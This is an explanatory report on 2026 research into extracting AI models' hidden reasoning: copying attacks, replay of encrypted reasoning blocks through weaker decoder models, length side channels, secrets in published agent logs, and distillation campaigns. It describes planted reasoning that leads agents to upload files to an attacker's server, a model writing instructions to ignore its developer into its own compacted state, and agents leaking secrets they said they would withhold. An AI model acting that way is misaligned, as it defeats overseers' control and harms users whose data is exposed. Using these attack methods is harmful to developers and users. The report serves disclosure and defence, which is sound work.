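|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.4% | 80% | 71% | 64% |
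| GLM-5.2 | 41.9% | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 30.8% | 19% | 12% | 37% |

Some copies were nearly perfect. On one physics question, DeepSeek wrote a hidden trace of 21,106 tokens, and the attack produced a copy of 21,109. Only 3 of the 1,132 lines differed, and only in their mathematical notation. Most failures were incomplete copies, and Qu and colleagues found no refusals among those.

On the OpenThoughts questions, the worked-examples attack met the same standard at most 1.9% of the time. Waiting until the user's next message to ask for the reasoning never met it, because by default the server has dropped the trace by then. The model then has nothing to copy and can only invent an explanation.

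Qu and colleagues also tested an idealised defence, deleting the trace after the first tool call. The attack's average success rate across the three models fell from 46% to zero. The models could still solve the problem and explain their solutions but could no longer reproduce the trace, which is the best evidence in any of the three papers that an attack copies hidden text.

### Why the evidence on proprietary models is weaker

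Qu and colleagues then strengthened the attack and tried it on five proprietary models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. They had no hidden traces from these models to compare the outputs with, only token counts and whatever summaries the APIs returned.

Across 400 questions, the share of extractions within 10% of the reported length ranged from 9.5% for Sonnet 4.6 to 36.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. With more room to reason, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 33,463 tokens against a reported 32,948. Some of the agreement in length comes from selection, because the attack keeps whichever version is closest to the reported length, and the tuning aimed at the same target. The researchers also had to count tokens with a substitute tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), so even a perfect copy might not match the reported length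 exactly.

The summaries can be used to check the content of the extracted text. Among extractions that had a summary and were within 30% of the reported length, the text supported an average of 85% to 99% of the summary's claims, depending on the model. For maths problems, this is not strong evidence that the text matches the hidden trace, because a summary mostly lists steps that any good solution would contain, and an invented explanation could score well too.

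The texts have features that polished explanations usually lack. Gemini 3.5 Flash's text on a chemistry question includes a made-up Google search, then switches to Chinese during an attempt to recall a textbook. The method copied traces well from the three models whose traces could be checked directly, so it probably also recovered a good deal of real hidden text from Gemini and Claude, though how often is unknown. The paper gives no success rate for OpenAI's models, and the fragments of o4-mini's reasoning that it prints come from failed attempts.

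Lu and colleagues have even less evidence. They state in the main text that they did not test commercial models, but an appendix describes a test on Gemini 3.5 Flash. They trained a larger student on the reasoning Gemini displayed, and the student's AIME 2025 score rose from 11.1% to 22.2%. The student evidently learned something from the displayed text, but it might also have learned from an invented explanation.

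### Giving the model somewhere else to reason

Luo and colleagues largely avoid the problem of copying. They switched off the model's hidden reasoning and required the model to begin by calling a tool with a free text field for its working, which the client could read. The result is new reasoning, since there was no hidden trace to recover, although the paper's subtitle refers to extracting hidden chain-of-thought.

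It could still be decoration, written after the model had already settled on an answer. In that case it should not make the answers any better. On 80 competition maths problems, it made them much better:

| Model | No reasoning | Hidden reasoning | Reasoning in the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 30.5% | 70.0% | 73.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 89.9% | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.5% | 86.3% | 85.0% |
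| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.5% | 77.5% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25.0% | 97.5% | 91.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not available | 97.5% | 93.8% |

Astra's hidden reasoning can't be turned off, so Luo and colleagues used the lowest reasoning setting. With the tool description they chose, the API reported no hidden reasoning tokens on 94% of the problems. Other descriptions left much more of Astra's reasoning in the hidden channel.

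For the two open-weight models, the researchers could also compare the wording of the tool text and the hidden traces. DeepSeek's text in the tool had an overlap score of 0.188 with its hidden traces, close to the 0.198 between two of its hidden traces. GLM-5.2's text matched less closely. The method worked less well outside mathematics and programming. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, Opus 4.8 scored 24% without reasoning, 33% with hidden reasoning and 27% with the tool.

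This makes the tool text a reasonable stand-in for private reasoning when studying how a model tackles a maths problem. It does not show what the model would have written in private, and Luo and colleagues say they cannot establish that for the closed models.

Luo and colleagues used the texts to compare how the closed models reason. All four models analysed the problem, planned, calculated, explored alternatives and checked results, but they differed in how much of this they wrote down. Luo and colleagues mapped each text as a tree, adding a node whenever the model started a step or returned to one. The median tree had 27 nodes for Astra, 60 for Sol, 96 for Opus 4.8 and 136 for Sonnet 5. The trees were about equally deep, so Astra went through a similar number of stages with fewer detours and repeats.

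Astra also skipped steps that the others spelled out. To count the valence electrons in a molecule, it wrote 48+18+36=102, while Sol and Opus first stated how many electrons each kind of atom contributes. The tool is unlikely to have caused this brevity, because Astra was also brief when the models reasoned in the hidden channel. There, the APIs reported an average of 2,903 reasoning tokens per maths problem for Astra and 27,846 for Sonnet 5.

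Terse reasoning may be less useful to someone who steals it. Luo and colleagues gave each model's working, without the final answer, to other models that had to solve the same problems with their own reasoning switched off. Strong models used Astra's working with almost no loss, but weaker ones often failed. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 18 problems wrong, and for 15 of those Astra's working contained the correct answer. Luo and colleagues suggest that the most capable model may not be a suitable teacher for a small student model, although they did not train any students.

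### What has changed since

Luo and colleagues' method failed completely on Claude Opus 5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Opus 5 refused to use the reasoning tool, though it would still show its working in an ordinary reply. The Fable models returned errors because they do not allow a client to switch off thinking or force the use of a tool. Anthropic's *Migration guide* lists the error for forced tools as a change in Fable 5.1, and the restriction still applies in Fable 5.2. This restriction may be unrelated to extraction, since Amazon's documentation for Claude lists forced tool use among the features that do not work with thinking, and the Fable models always think. According to WaveSpeedAI, a company that sells access to AI models, Fable 5 has a classifier that declines requests resembling attempts to extract reasoning and labels them as such.

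Qu and colleagues reported their attack to Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, but their paper describes no fixes. OpenAI disrupted a campaign in July 2026 whose operators had got its models to reproduce hidden reasoning. It then added checks that hold back output if it might expose a reasoning trace. Guarding against attacks through tool output still required further checks, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

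OpenAI published results for its newer safeguards in November. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI's automated attackers recovered reasoning from the current request in 22.9% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra and 0.9% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from an earlier request, the rate fell from 54.0% to 0.2%. The GPT-6 Astra figures are the firmest evidence that prompting could extract hidden reasoning from a leading proprietary model, because OpenAI, unlike outside researchers, has the real traces and can check what its attackers recover.

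## Replaying encrypted reasoning in another session or model

An attacker who can't get a model to repeat its reasoning can instead try session replay, which means submitting an encrypted reasoning block somewhere other than its original place in the conversation. The developer's server decrypts the block and adds the reasoning trace to a model's input. The attacker then has to get that model to reveal the text.

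### Green's experiments

In May 2026, Matthew Green was connecting an AI agent to Claude when he saw an error message about a signature in a thinking block and wondered why anyone would sign a model's thoughts. He spent about twenty hours investigating, with OpenAI's coding agent Codex running most of the tests, and described the results in Cryptography Engineering.

The APIs rejected altered blocks but accepted unaltered ones from other sessions and accounts. Acceptance alone did not show that a model had read the reasoning trace, because a server can decrypt a block and still leave the trace out of the model's input. Most of the time, Green saw no sign that a model had read the replayed text.

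In the clearest case, GPT-5.5 reasoned about a social security number in one session. Green replayed the encrypted reasoning block in a new session on another account, and the model wrote out the same number without being asked. Nothing else connected the two sessions, so the number must have come from the block.

Green inferred from the replays between accounts that each company was probably using a single global key. If OpenAI gave every account its own key, a server handling a request from account B would use B's key, and a block sealed with A's key would fail the tag check. The inference could be wrong, because a server could hold many keys and use a block's header to find the one that sealed it. Either way, the server was not checking which account the block came from. A single key would matter most to customers who have asked the developer to store nothing, because their reasoning would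 be sealed under the same key as everyone else's, and Green believed that this key rarely changed.

### What Green could not extract

The social security number had appeared by luck, but Green then tried to extract secrets deliberately. He got a model to think about sensitive information in one session, replayed the reasoning block in another, and encouraged the model there to disclose whatever it had. This worked poorly if he had told the model in the first session to keep the information from the user. The model mostly obeyed even in the new session, perhaps because the trace mentioned the instruction as well as the secret. Green still believed some wording would work, but he never found it, and he published partly so that someone else could try.

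Green had more success with a slower method that needs no replay. The length of an encrypted reasoning block reveals roughly how much the model reasoned. He hid an eight-bit secret in an application's instructions, with an order never to reveal it, and asked the model to do a short calculation if a particular bit was 0 and a very long one if it was 1. The visible answer was the same either way, but the amount of reasoning differed. Ten trials per bit gave a usable signal. Response times gave a similar signal, so the method might also work through a chat window that never exposes the blocks.

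Green hoped to recover the developers' own hidden instructions in this way. Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both refused to help, so he switched to Kimi 2.6, a Chinese model, which did not refuse. The attempt still failed because GPT and Claude have no such instructions when a customer uses them through the API, although both produced plausible ones when pressed.

Green reported the replays and the length signal to both companies through their bug bounty programmes. OpenAI said it could not reproduce his results. Green sent his scripts, but too late. Anthropic said it saw no security implications in either finding, though it might warn application developers to be more careful. Green thought this was reasonable, since he couldn't name a serious harm himself. He still advised both companies to stop blocks from working in other sessions and accounts before somebody found a harmful use for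 them.

### Three kinds of compatibility

Panfilov and colleagues found one by early July. They distinguish three ways in which a block can be portable, each with a legitimate use:

| Compatibility | What a user can do | Legitimate use | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-session | Reorder blocks, or reuse one from an earlier conversation | Editing or shortening a long history | A genuine trace inside a conversation that the attacker controls |
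| Cross-user | Submit a block from somebody else's account | Resuming a run that another person has shared | Access to other people's traces |
| Cross-model | Submit one model's block to another model | Switching models in the middle of a task | A choice of which model will read the trace |

An attack may need only some of these kinds of compatibility. A company that wants to train a student model on Claude's reasoning can produce the blocks with its own account, so it needs cross-session and cross-model compatibility but not cross-user compatibility. A thief who finds a stranger's block in a public log does need cross-user compatibility. Tying blocks to accounts would therefore protect customers from one another but do little to stop the company.

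Panfilov and colleagues tested cross-model compatibility on six models from each developer. That gives 36 pairings per developer, including each model with its own blocks. They counted a pairing as compatible only if the second model made use of the injected reasoning, which is a stricter test than whether the API accepted the block. In July 2026, the results were:

| Family | Models tested | Which blocks worked where | Compatible pairings |
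|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Fable 5, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | Any model could use any block, except that only Fable 5 could use Fable 5's | 31 of 36 |
| GPT | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, o4-mini | The three GPT-5.6 models could use any block; the older models could use only their own | 21 of 36 |
| Gemini | 3.1 Pro, 3 Pro, Robotics 1.6, 3.5 Flash, 3 Flash, 3.1 Flash-Lite | Any model could use any block | 36 of 36 |

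OpenAI's system prevented older models from reading the newest models' reasoning, but it did not prevent weaker models of the same generation from doing so. Luna, the cheapest GPT-5.6 model, could read everything that Sol, the strongest, had written.

Fable 5 was the only Claude model with any such protection. The other models could not use its reasoning, though it could use theirs. Anthropic evidently had a way to restrict reasoning blocks by model in July but had not applied it to the other Claude models.

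The Claude results differ from Green's. In May, he could move OpenAI's blocks between models but found the Claude models "fussy" about it. About five weeks later, Panfilov and colleagues found only the Fable 5 exception. Anthropic may have changed its rules, or the two tests may have differed. Models differed in where in a conversation they accepted replayed reasoning, so a test that worked on one Claude model could fail on another. Green didn't list the Claude models he paired, so it's impossible to tell which explanation is right.

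### A weaker model as the decoder

Whereas Green had tried to persuade a model to reveal what it had read, Panfilov and colleagues tried different models. In each family, they looked for a decoder model, meaning one that they could induce to write out the contents of a replayed block.

Panfilov and colleagues illustrate the attack with an example in which a customer asks Opus 4.8 for the largest prime factor of 8,139,881. Opus tries some small primes in its hidden reasoning, finds that the number is 1,627 × 5,003, and answers 5,003. The customer receives that answer and an encrypted block containing the reasoning, then includes the block in a new conversation with Haiku 4.5, a cheaper Claude model. Anthropic's server confirms that the block is genuine, decrypts it and gives Haiku the trace as if it were Haiku's own earlier reasoning. Haiku's training against disclosing such text is weaker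 than Opus's, and the researchers got it to copy the trace into its visible answer.

The flaw was that the server would decrypt Opus's reasoning for any compatible model, so the reasoning's secrecy depended on the least protected of those models. Cryptographers call a service that can be used this way a decryption oracle, because it decrypts messages for people who do not have the key. The cipher was not broken, and the authentication tag correctly showed that Anthropic had sealed the block. Only Haiku, at the last step, did not work as designed. Training Opus to refuse more firmly would not have helped, because nobody asked Opus to disclose anything.

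The attack also avoids the places where a developer is most likely to look. A direct attack on Opus has to get past its refusals and the input and output filters. In a replay attack, Opus receives an ordinary maths or programming question, and the suspicious request goes to a cheap model that the developer may monitor less closely. If the attacker takes the block from a published log, they don't need to send Opus a request.

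The researchers chose the weakest model in each family that could do the job. For Claude, they used Haiku 4.5. For OpenAI, they used GPT-5.6 Luna, the least capable model that could read traces from all the earlier generations. For Google, they used Gemini Robotics 1.6 because it could read reasoning from both the Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 series. The even smaller 3.1 Flash-Lite could not use the 2.5 models' reasoning blocks.

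Haiku was easier to exploit as a decoder than Luna. One fixed request to Haiku worked for every Claude trace in the main test. Luna required different requests for different blocks, repeated attempts, and workarounds for OpenAI's safeguards against distillation. Better protection on the decoder made the attack slower and more laborious but did not prevent it.

### How faithful the copies were

Panfilov and colleagues compared the texts by length because they did not have the original traces to compare word for word. They gave each of 17 models 120 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and recorded the number of reasoning tokens the API reported for each solution. The researchers assumed this number was exact because developers charge by it.

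They then decoded each block and sent the recovered text, as ordinary input, to the model that had written the original. The API counted those tokens too. Counting both versions with the same model avoided the tokenizer mismatch that affected the tool-call attack by Qu and colleagues. The measure of fidelity was a simple ratio:

$$r = \frac{\text{tokens in the recovered text}}{\text{reasoning tokens reported by the API}}$$

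The median ratio was 1.00 for all three developers, and between 82% and 89% of traces came within 5% of their original length. On proprietary models, the attack by Qu and colleagues met a looser limit of 10% in little more than a third of attempts at best. The two studies used different questions, but the large gap suggests that replay was a much more reliable way to get a complete trace. The researchers capped generation at 12,000 tokens, so the replay test doesn't cover very long traces.

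A copy can match the original's length without matching its text. The decoder generates the copy one token at a time, with some randomness, and can make mistakes. The length ratio could still be 1.00 if the decoder replaced 1,627 with a different number, corrected an error in Opus's arithmetic, or dropped one paragraph and padded another.

Matching lengths are better evidence that the model did not invent the whole text. If it had made up a derivation from the question and answer, there would be no reason for the length to match the original's, whether that was 700 tokens or 9,000. The recovered texts also contained about five times as much reasoning as the official summaries. Some texts recovered from publicly posted logs included passwords and API keys, a few of which did not appear in the visible conversation.

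In the paper, the researchers say they cannot guarantee that the recovered text is exactly the model's private reasoning, but co-author Luca Beurer-Kellner writes in Panfilov and colleagues' online account that it "can be treated as the original". Beurer-Kellner's description is fair enough for someone training a student model, since a few wrong words in a long trace would hardly matter. The paper's caution matters more when somebody quotes a single striking sentence as evidence of what Claude or GPT was reasoning about, because that sentence could be the decoder's mistake.

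### What decoding cost

The decoder is a cheap model by design, which made the attack cheap too. Panfilov and colleagues estimate the cost of decoding 10,000 traces with Haiku 4.5, allowing 12,000 tokens of input and 12,000 of output for each:

$$10{,}000 \times 12{,}000 = 120 \text{ million tokens in, and the same number out}$$

At Haiku's standard prices, the total is about $720, which is 7.2 cents per trace or $6 per million tokens of recovered reasoning. Shorter traces would cost less.

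The estimate excludes failed attempts, which would add more to the cost for a resistant decoder such as Luna. It also excludes the cost of producing the traces, which an attacker pays at the stronger model's rates unless the blocks come from other people's logs. The researchers spent about $30,000 on API credits for the whole project.

Ten thousand traces is enough for a useful experiment. Lu and colleagues trained their small student model on responses to the same number of questions. A large company would want far more. Zhu Wenjia of ByteDance spoke of a few trillion tokens of distilled data, and at Haiku's prices decoding would cost about $6 million per trillion. A well-funded competitor could afford that, but would find it harder to escape notice, because it would have to send more than 80 million requests of this size for each trillion tokens.

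### Disclosure and fixes

Before publishing, Panfilov and colleagues sent their methods and preliminary findings to the three developers, Microsoft, and Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets. The Indian Express reports that the companies received the warning in July and that each then changed its API. As far as Green knew, his report two months earlier had led to no such changes. The new report probably had more effect because it included readable traces from leading models, whereas Green had one stray number.

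Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman told Wired that the company had "begun building short-term mitigations for the replay behaviors". He denied that the researchers had accessed Anthropic's infrastructure or recovered encryption keys or personal data from its systems. This is compatible with the paper, since the attack needed no key or break-in and the personal data came from transcripts that users had posted online.

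By August 2026, Panfilov and colleagues could no longer reproduce their main results against any of the three developers, which they attributed to the developers' fixes. According to Beurer-Kellner, the developers had largely solved the problem by checking blocks more strictly, for example by including session information so that a block would open only in its original conversation and for the model that produced it.

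Such a check prevents a weaker model from reading the block, but the original model still has to read it. Panfilov and colleagues therefore call encrypted reasoning only "semi-hidden", because anyone who can get the original model to disclose its reasoning doesn't need a decoder. OpenAI's later tests support them. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, after the August fixes, but OpenAI's automated attackers still extracted reasoning from an earlier request in more than half of their attempts. Newer safeguards in GPT-6.2 Astra stopped nearly all such attempts.

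Anthropic no longer holds that replay has no security implications. Its notice to customers, *Preserved thinking*, acknowledges that a user could get Claude to print its reasoning by editing the conversation before a thinking block, and describes such editing as a common technique in industrial-scale distillation. Anthropic's API now checks that the instructions, tools and messages before a block are the ones that produced it. The check covers every account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1 and the 5.5 models, it covers only accounts opened since 31 August, because Anthropic sees the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) estimates from early evidence that new methods have cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. That estimate is for distillation in general and doesn't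 show how much of the reduction came from stopping replay.

OpenAI's August fix stopped other models from reading a replayed reasoning block, but it did not cover compaction, an API feature in which a model condenses a long conversation into an encrypted item that the client can send back later. Compaction was not covered because the model that condensed the conversation was the same one that had produced the reasoning. In August, Xint, a company that uses AI to find software flaws, discovered that reasoning could pass into the condensed item and that a different model could then read it. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* describes how Xint recovered GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning through two much older models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. The attack succeeded at every reasoning setting that Xint tried. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 23 October and paid Xint $6,000.

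## Secrets, withheld content and hidden instructions in reasoning blocks

Session replay is also a risk to people who have never tried to extract reasoning. Before the fixes of August 2026, an attacker could use an ordinary account to submit a stranger's encrypted reasoning block and get a model to write out the block's contents. Many developers had posted such blocks online in session logs, the transcripts that coding agents save to disk.

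Researchers publish these logs so that others can check or continue an experiment, and open-source developers share them as training material for better coding agents. Hugging Face made this easier in April 2026, when it began to accept logs from Claude Code and Codex. Its announcement, *Agent Traces on the Hub* (2026), invited users to upload the files "as-is", but its guide, *Agent Traces*, warns that logs can include secrets and personal data and advises users to review and redact them first.

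A developer can follow that advice for the readable text but not for an encrypted block. If the model mentioned a password while reasoning, deleting it from every visible message still leaves a copy in the block. The developer can't read the block to check for the password or remove only that part, because any change makes the whole block invalid. Automatic scanners don't help either, since they look for recognisable patterns and encrypted text has none. Even readable reasoning may contain paraphrased secrets that a scan misses, according to the documentation for *opentraces*, a tool that scans logs for secrets before publishing them.

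### What the public logs contained

Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 logs from Hugging Face and GitHub and used replay to decode 315,320 reasoning blocks from them. About three quarters of the blocks came from GPT models and the rest from Claude.

Claude Haiku 4.5 then searched the decoded text for sensitive values and flagged 27,165 blocks. Many of these hits were harmless, such as placeholders or setting names. A second classifier judged 6,950 of the flagged blocks and found a real sensitive value in 1,028, or 0.3% of all the blocks searched. The true share is higher if any of the other flagged blocks also held one.

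The risk was much greater per session than per block, because a session contained 47 blocks on average. At least one block leaked something in 328 sessions, or 4.9%. Logs from real users yielded 62 API keys (strings that let a program use a service in the owner's name), 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private keys.

The paper gives several totals, which differ mainly in whether they include benchmark runs. In these, an agent performs test tasks, sometimes with the passport number and payment card of an invented person, so much of the personal information from them is fictional. After the removal of duplicates, the counts were:

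| Type of value | All sessions | Genuine user sessions | Genuine sessions, only in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 367 | 204 | 13 |
| Credentials | 182 | 126 | 16 |
| Technical identifiers | 363 | 351 | 30 |
| Other | 29 | 23 | 5 |
| Total | 941 | 704 | 64 |

The 367 personal items and 182 credentials in the paper's abstract therefore include benchmark runs. The paper's total of 912 also includes benchmark runs but excludes the "other" row.

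The figure of 704 overstates the number of useful secrets, because 279 of the items are file and repository paths, few of which would be much use to a thief. The second classifier was instructed to reject file paths, but it may have kept them because it assessed some values in groups and accepted a whole group if one value was real. The 62 API keys are more worrying, but nobody tested whether they still worked. The classifier checked only whether a value had the form of a real credential, and it was instructed to ignore any claim that the owner had cancelled the key.

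Panfilov and colleagues expect private logs to contain more secrets than published ones. *Soei* (2026), a paper about recording what coding agents do, offers some evidence from five months of one developer's logs. Strings that looked like credentials appeared in 16 of 45 sessions. Of the affected records, 44 were messages from the developer, 654 were messages from the agent and 628 were inputs to tools, so the agent repeated these strings far more often than the developer typed them.

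### Why some secrets appeared only in the reasoning

Of the 704 items, 640 also appeared in the readable part of the log, so a thief could have obtained them without decoding anything. The other 64, including 11 API keys and 2 passwords, appeared only in the reasoning.

Panfilov and colleagues suggest two explanations. The user may have removed the value from the visible text before publishing the log but been unable to remove it from the block. Or the model may have recalled the value from a memory of earlier work, as Claude Opus 4.7 did with a database server's address in one decoded trace. A third possibility is that the decoder model miscopied the value. A key with one wrong character would look like a different key that appeared nowhere else in the session.

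Replay could also expose more than these 64 items. Even if every user had carefully cleaned the visible text, the blocks would still have contained all 62 API keys.

Asking an agent to remove private information from a session or a code repository can itself cause a leak. The model rereads the material and often lists the values it has to remove in its hidden reasoning, so the visible result can be clean while the log gains a new block with the secrets gathered in one place. Panfilov and colleagues found an example in which GPT-5.2 Codex restated the API keys it had to remove before a repository went public. In another trace, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote out a user's API key in full, then wrote a note not to repeat it in the reply.

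*Leaky Thoughts* (2025) found the same behaviour in models whose reasoning was readable. When asked for a user's age, a model would write the actual age in its reasoning even if it had been told to keep such details anonymous. The researchers could suppress this by replacing the private values in the reasoning, but that made the model less useful. Models apparently work better when their reasoning contains the real value, which makes this kind of leak difficult to train away.

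### Harmful detail behind a harmless answer

A reasoning block can also hold information that the model deliberately withheld from the user. Panfilov and colleagues adapted a question about theft from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and put it to Claude Opus 4.8. The visible answer contained only advice on preventing theft, but the decoded trace also described weaknesses that a thief could exploit.

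A filter that checks only the answer would have found nothing to block here. Anyone who publishes a safety test could face the same problem, since a publishable refusal may come with reasoning that is unfit to publish.

This single demonstration, about a fairly ordinary crime, shows that an answer can omit harmful detail that the trace contains, but not how often this happens or whether a trace would help someone with a more dangerous plan. Panfilov and colleagues count the result in favour of encryption, because encryption lets a model consider harmful information without passing it on, but they count the leaked secrets and the attack that follows against it.

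### Instructions that pass for the model's own thoughts

Replay also let attackers feed a model false reasoning, which the encryption was partly meant to prevent. An attacker could get a model to accept a malicious instruction in its reasoning, save that reasoning block and insert it into another session.

This attack targets people who continue someone else's session. Long agent runs are expensive, so a researcher may prefer to resume a published run near its end rather than repeat it. The model then reads the planted block as its own earlier reasoning. The victim can't read the block to check it for hidden instructions, whereas in an ordinary prompt injection a careful person can find them in the web page or document given to the model.

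Panfilov and colleagues demonstrated this twice. In the first test, they had OpenAI's o4-mini reason about an instruction to back up presentation files to an outside address. They moved the resulting reasoning block into a session with GPT-5.6 Sol and asked for a script to add a closing slide to a presentation. The script added the slide but also uploaded the presentation to the attacker's server.

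The second test used a long run by Claude Opus 4.7 on PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents carry out AI research. Haiku 4.5 produced the planted reasoning, which the researchers inserted near the end of the run. When they resumed the run as a victim would, Opus kept a file of notes about its research methods and uploaded it to the attacker's server after every change. In both tests, a weaker model wrote the reasoning that misled a stronger one.

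The first attack left a readable trace, although the paper describes it as leaving none for a monitor to catch. The instruction was hidden, but the script the user received contained the upload. An agent that sends files to a server also has to run a command, which a monitor can watch for. Such a monitor might stop the upload without revealing why the agent attempted it. The paper gives no success rate, so the two demonstrations don't show how often the attack would succeed.

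In Cryptography Engineering, Matthew Green raised a related risk for applications with a chat window. If an application lets users insert structured data into the conversation, and not just text, a user could add a reasoning block from elsewhere. Green advised developers to check what users submit.

Anthropic's newer check on the messages before a reasoning block makes hidden instructions much harder to plant. The attacker has to leave the message that prompted the malicious reasoning where the victim can see it, because removing it makes the block invalid.

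A model can also put unwanted instructions into its own encrypted state without an outside attacker. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OpenAI disclosed in a September report that an unreleased model had occasionally done this during training. When the model condensed a long conversation, it wrote unauthorised instructions into the summary, including one to ignore messages from the developer.

### Learning a secret from the length of the reasoning

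In Green's other method, the attacker gives the model a task whose difficulty depends on one bit of a secret in an application's instructions, so the amount of reasoning reveals that bit. This requires no decryption or replay.

That difference shows up in the size of the encrypted block, the number of reasoning tokens the API reports, and the response time. Green ran 80 trials on a single byte and could tell its four 1s from its four 0s. At the same rate of ten trials per bit, a 40-character password stored as 320 bits would take 3,200 requests, which would be slow but could be automated.

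Neither a better cipher nor tying each block to its session would help. A cipher hides a text's content but not its length, and the attacker never moves a block to another session. A developer could hide block size by padding all blocks to the same size or keeping the traces on its own server. The attacker could still use the token count, because customers pay for hidden tokens and need to know how many they used. Even if the developer hid that number too, more reasoning would still take more time. To hide the difference completely, the developer would have to delay every easy answer to take as long as a hard one.

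Ordinary internet encryption has a similar weakness. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes how an eavesdropper can infer the topic of a user's prompt from the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets that carry the response. Unlike the eavesdropper, Green's attacker chooses the question and can design it to make the difference in length as large as possible.

The remaining option is to stop the model from reasoning about the secret. Green suggested checking each request against a policy before the model starts to work on it, but pointed out that applying the policy often requires reasoning too. Telling the model to keep quiet isn't enough. *AgentTell* (2026) tested agents that browse the web while knowing something private about a user. In 1,383 sessions, the agent noted that it would not share what it knew, but it gave the secret away in 784 of them (57%). In one case, Claude wrote that it would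 not tell a new website which subscription plan the user had, then opened that site's guide to the same plan.

Application developers can avoid the problem by keeping secrets away from the model where possible, for example by letting a tool look up the password itself. Green recovered only secrets planted for the test, so it is unclear how well the method would work against a real application, where the attacker wouldn't know in advance what to look for.

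### Publishing logs, and protecting those already public

Anyone who publishes a log should first delete every encrypted reasoning block in it. Panfilov and colleagues recommend this whenever the agent had access to private information. Deletion is the only reliable remedy because users can't remove private information from inside a block. Readers couldn't have read the blocks anyway, but without them they can't continue the run with the model's earlier reasoning intact.

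Logs may contain unreadable text besides reasoning blocks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents*, Codex began in June 2026 to encrypt the tasks that a main agent gives its subagents, so these appear in session histories as unreadable text. A publisher can't check this text for secrets, so it is safer to remove it too.

The readable text still needs cleaning, since it contained most of the secrets the scan found. Hugging Face suggests asking the agent to upload the logs, which is convenient, but a user who also asks it to find the secrets should delete the reasoning blocks afterwards, including those produced during the clean-up.

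Scanners are useful but miss many secrets. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in public copies of a Claude Code settings file. The file stores commands that the user has approved, including any passwords in them. Common scanners often overlooked these secrets because a password typed into a command can look like an ordinary word. Cybernews advises developers to keep agents' folders out of their code repositories.

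Deleting a public log does not remove any copies that others have already made. Luca Beurer-Kellner, in Panfilov and colleagues' online account, advises users to treat everything the model reasoned about as disclosed. Raymond (2026), in *AIの“秘密の思考”が抜き取られるおそれ 過去にログを公開した開発者は要注意*, similarly advises developers to check whether old logs contained passwords or API keys, and to change them if necessary. Changing credentials does not help with the 130 names and 36 postal addresses that the scan found in genuine sessions.

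Only the AI developers can protect that information, by retiring the keys that sealed the old blocks and refusing to open anything sealed with them. Stricter checks on new blocks don't protect the old ones, because the old ones contain no record of the user or session they came from. If a server still opens old blocks for any purpose, their secrecy depends on every other safeguard working, and safeguards can fail. Xint found, for example, that compaction bypassed OpenAI's August fix. Retiring the keys would prevent any copy of the old logs from being decoded, but customers could no longer resume old sessions with the reasoning intact. It also wouldn't protect blocks that somebody decoded before the keys changed.

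## Extraction campaigns reported in 2026

Companies were trying to collect the reasoning of Claude, GPT and Gemini in bulk months before researchers published a working replay attack in August 2026. Most of the public evidence comes from the three models' developers, and the rest from US government agencies. The developers usually measure a campaign's size in exchanges (one request and its reply). These totals are a poor measure of how much hidden reasoning anyone obtained, because most of the exchanges may have been ordinary questions and answers.

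### The first reports, in February

On 12 February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to make Gemini show its full reasoning instead of a summary. The prompts specified which language Gemini should think in and covered many kinds of tasks. Google inferred that the attackers wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

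Google says it recognised the attack in real time and "lowered the risk of this particular attack", protecting its internal traces. It does not say how many attempts worked before that or name the attackers. It attributes extraction attempts in general to private companies and researchers around the world, and says it had seen no direct attacks on its models by the state-backed hacking groups it tracks.

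In the same month, OpenAI complained to US lawmakers about DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2026) quotes OpenAI's letter as describing "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models" through new and better disguised methods. According to Just Security, a US law and policy journal, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code for accessing American models.

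Anthropic published much more detail on 23 February. It accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of making over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax made over 13 million of them, mainly to collect examples of coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic mentions no attempt by MiniMax to obtain hidden reasoning.

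Moonshot made over 3.4 million exchanges, also largely about coding, data analysis and tool use. In a later phase, it tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Anthropic does not say how many exchanges belonged to that phase or how many succeeded.

DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, at over 150,000 exchanges, or about 1% of the total, but part of it directly targeted reasoning. Some prompts gave Claude a finished response and asked it to imagine the reasoning behind it and write it out step by step. This is a form of trace inversion, which means generating a plausible trace without access to the real one, so the result is not a copy of Claude's hidden reasoning. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning and rewrite politically sensitive questions in forms that would satisfy Chinese censors.

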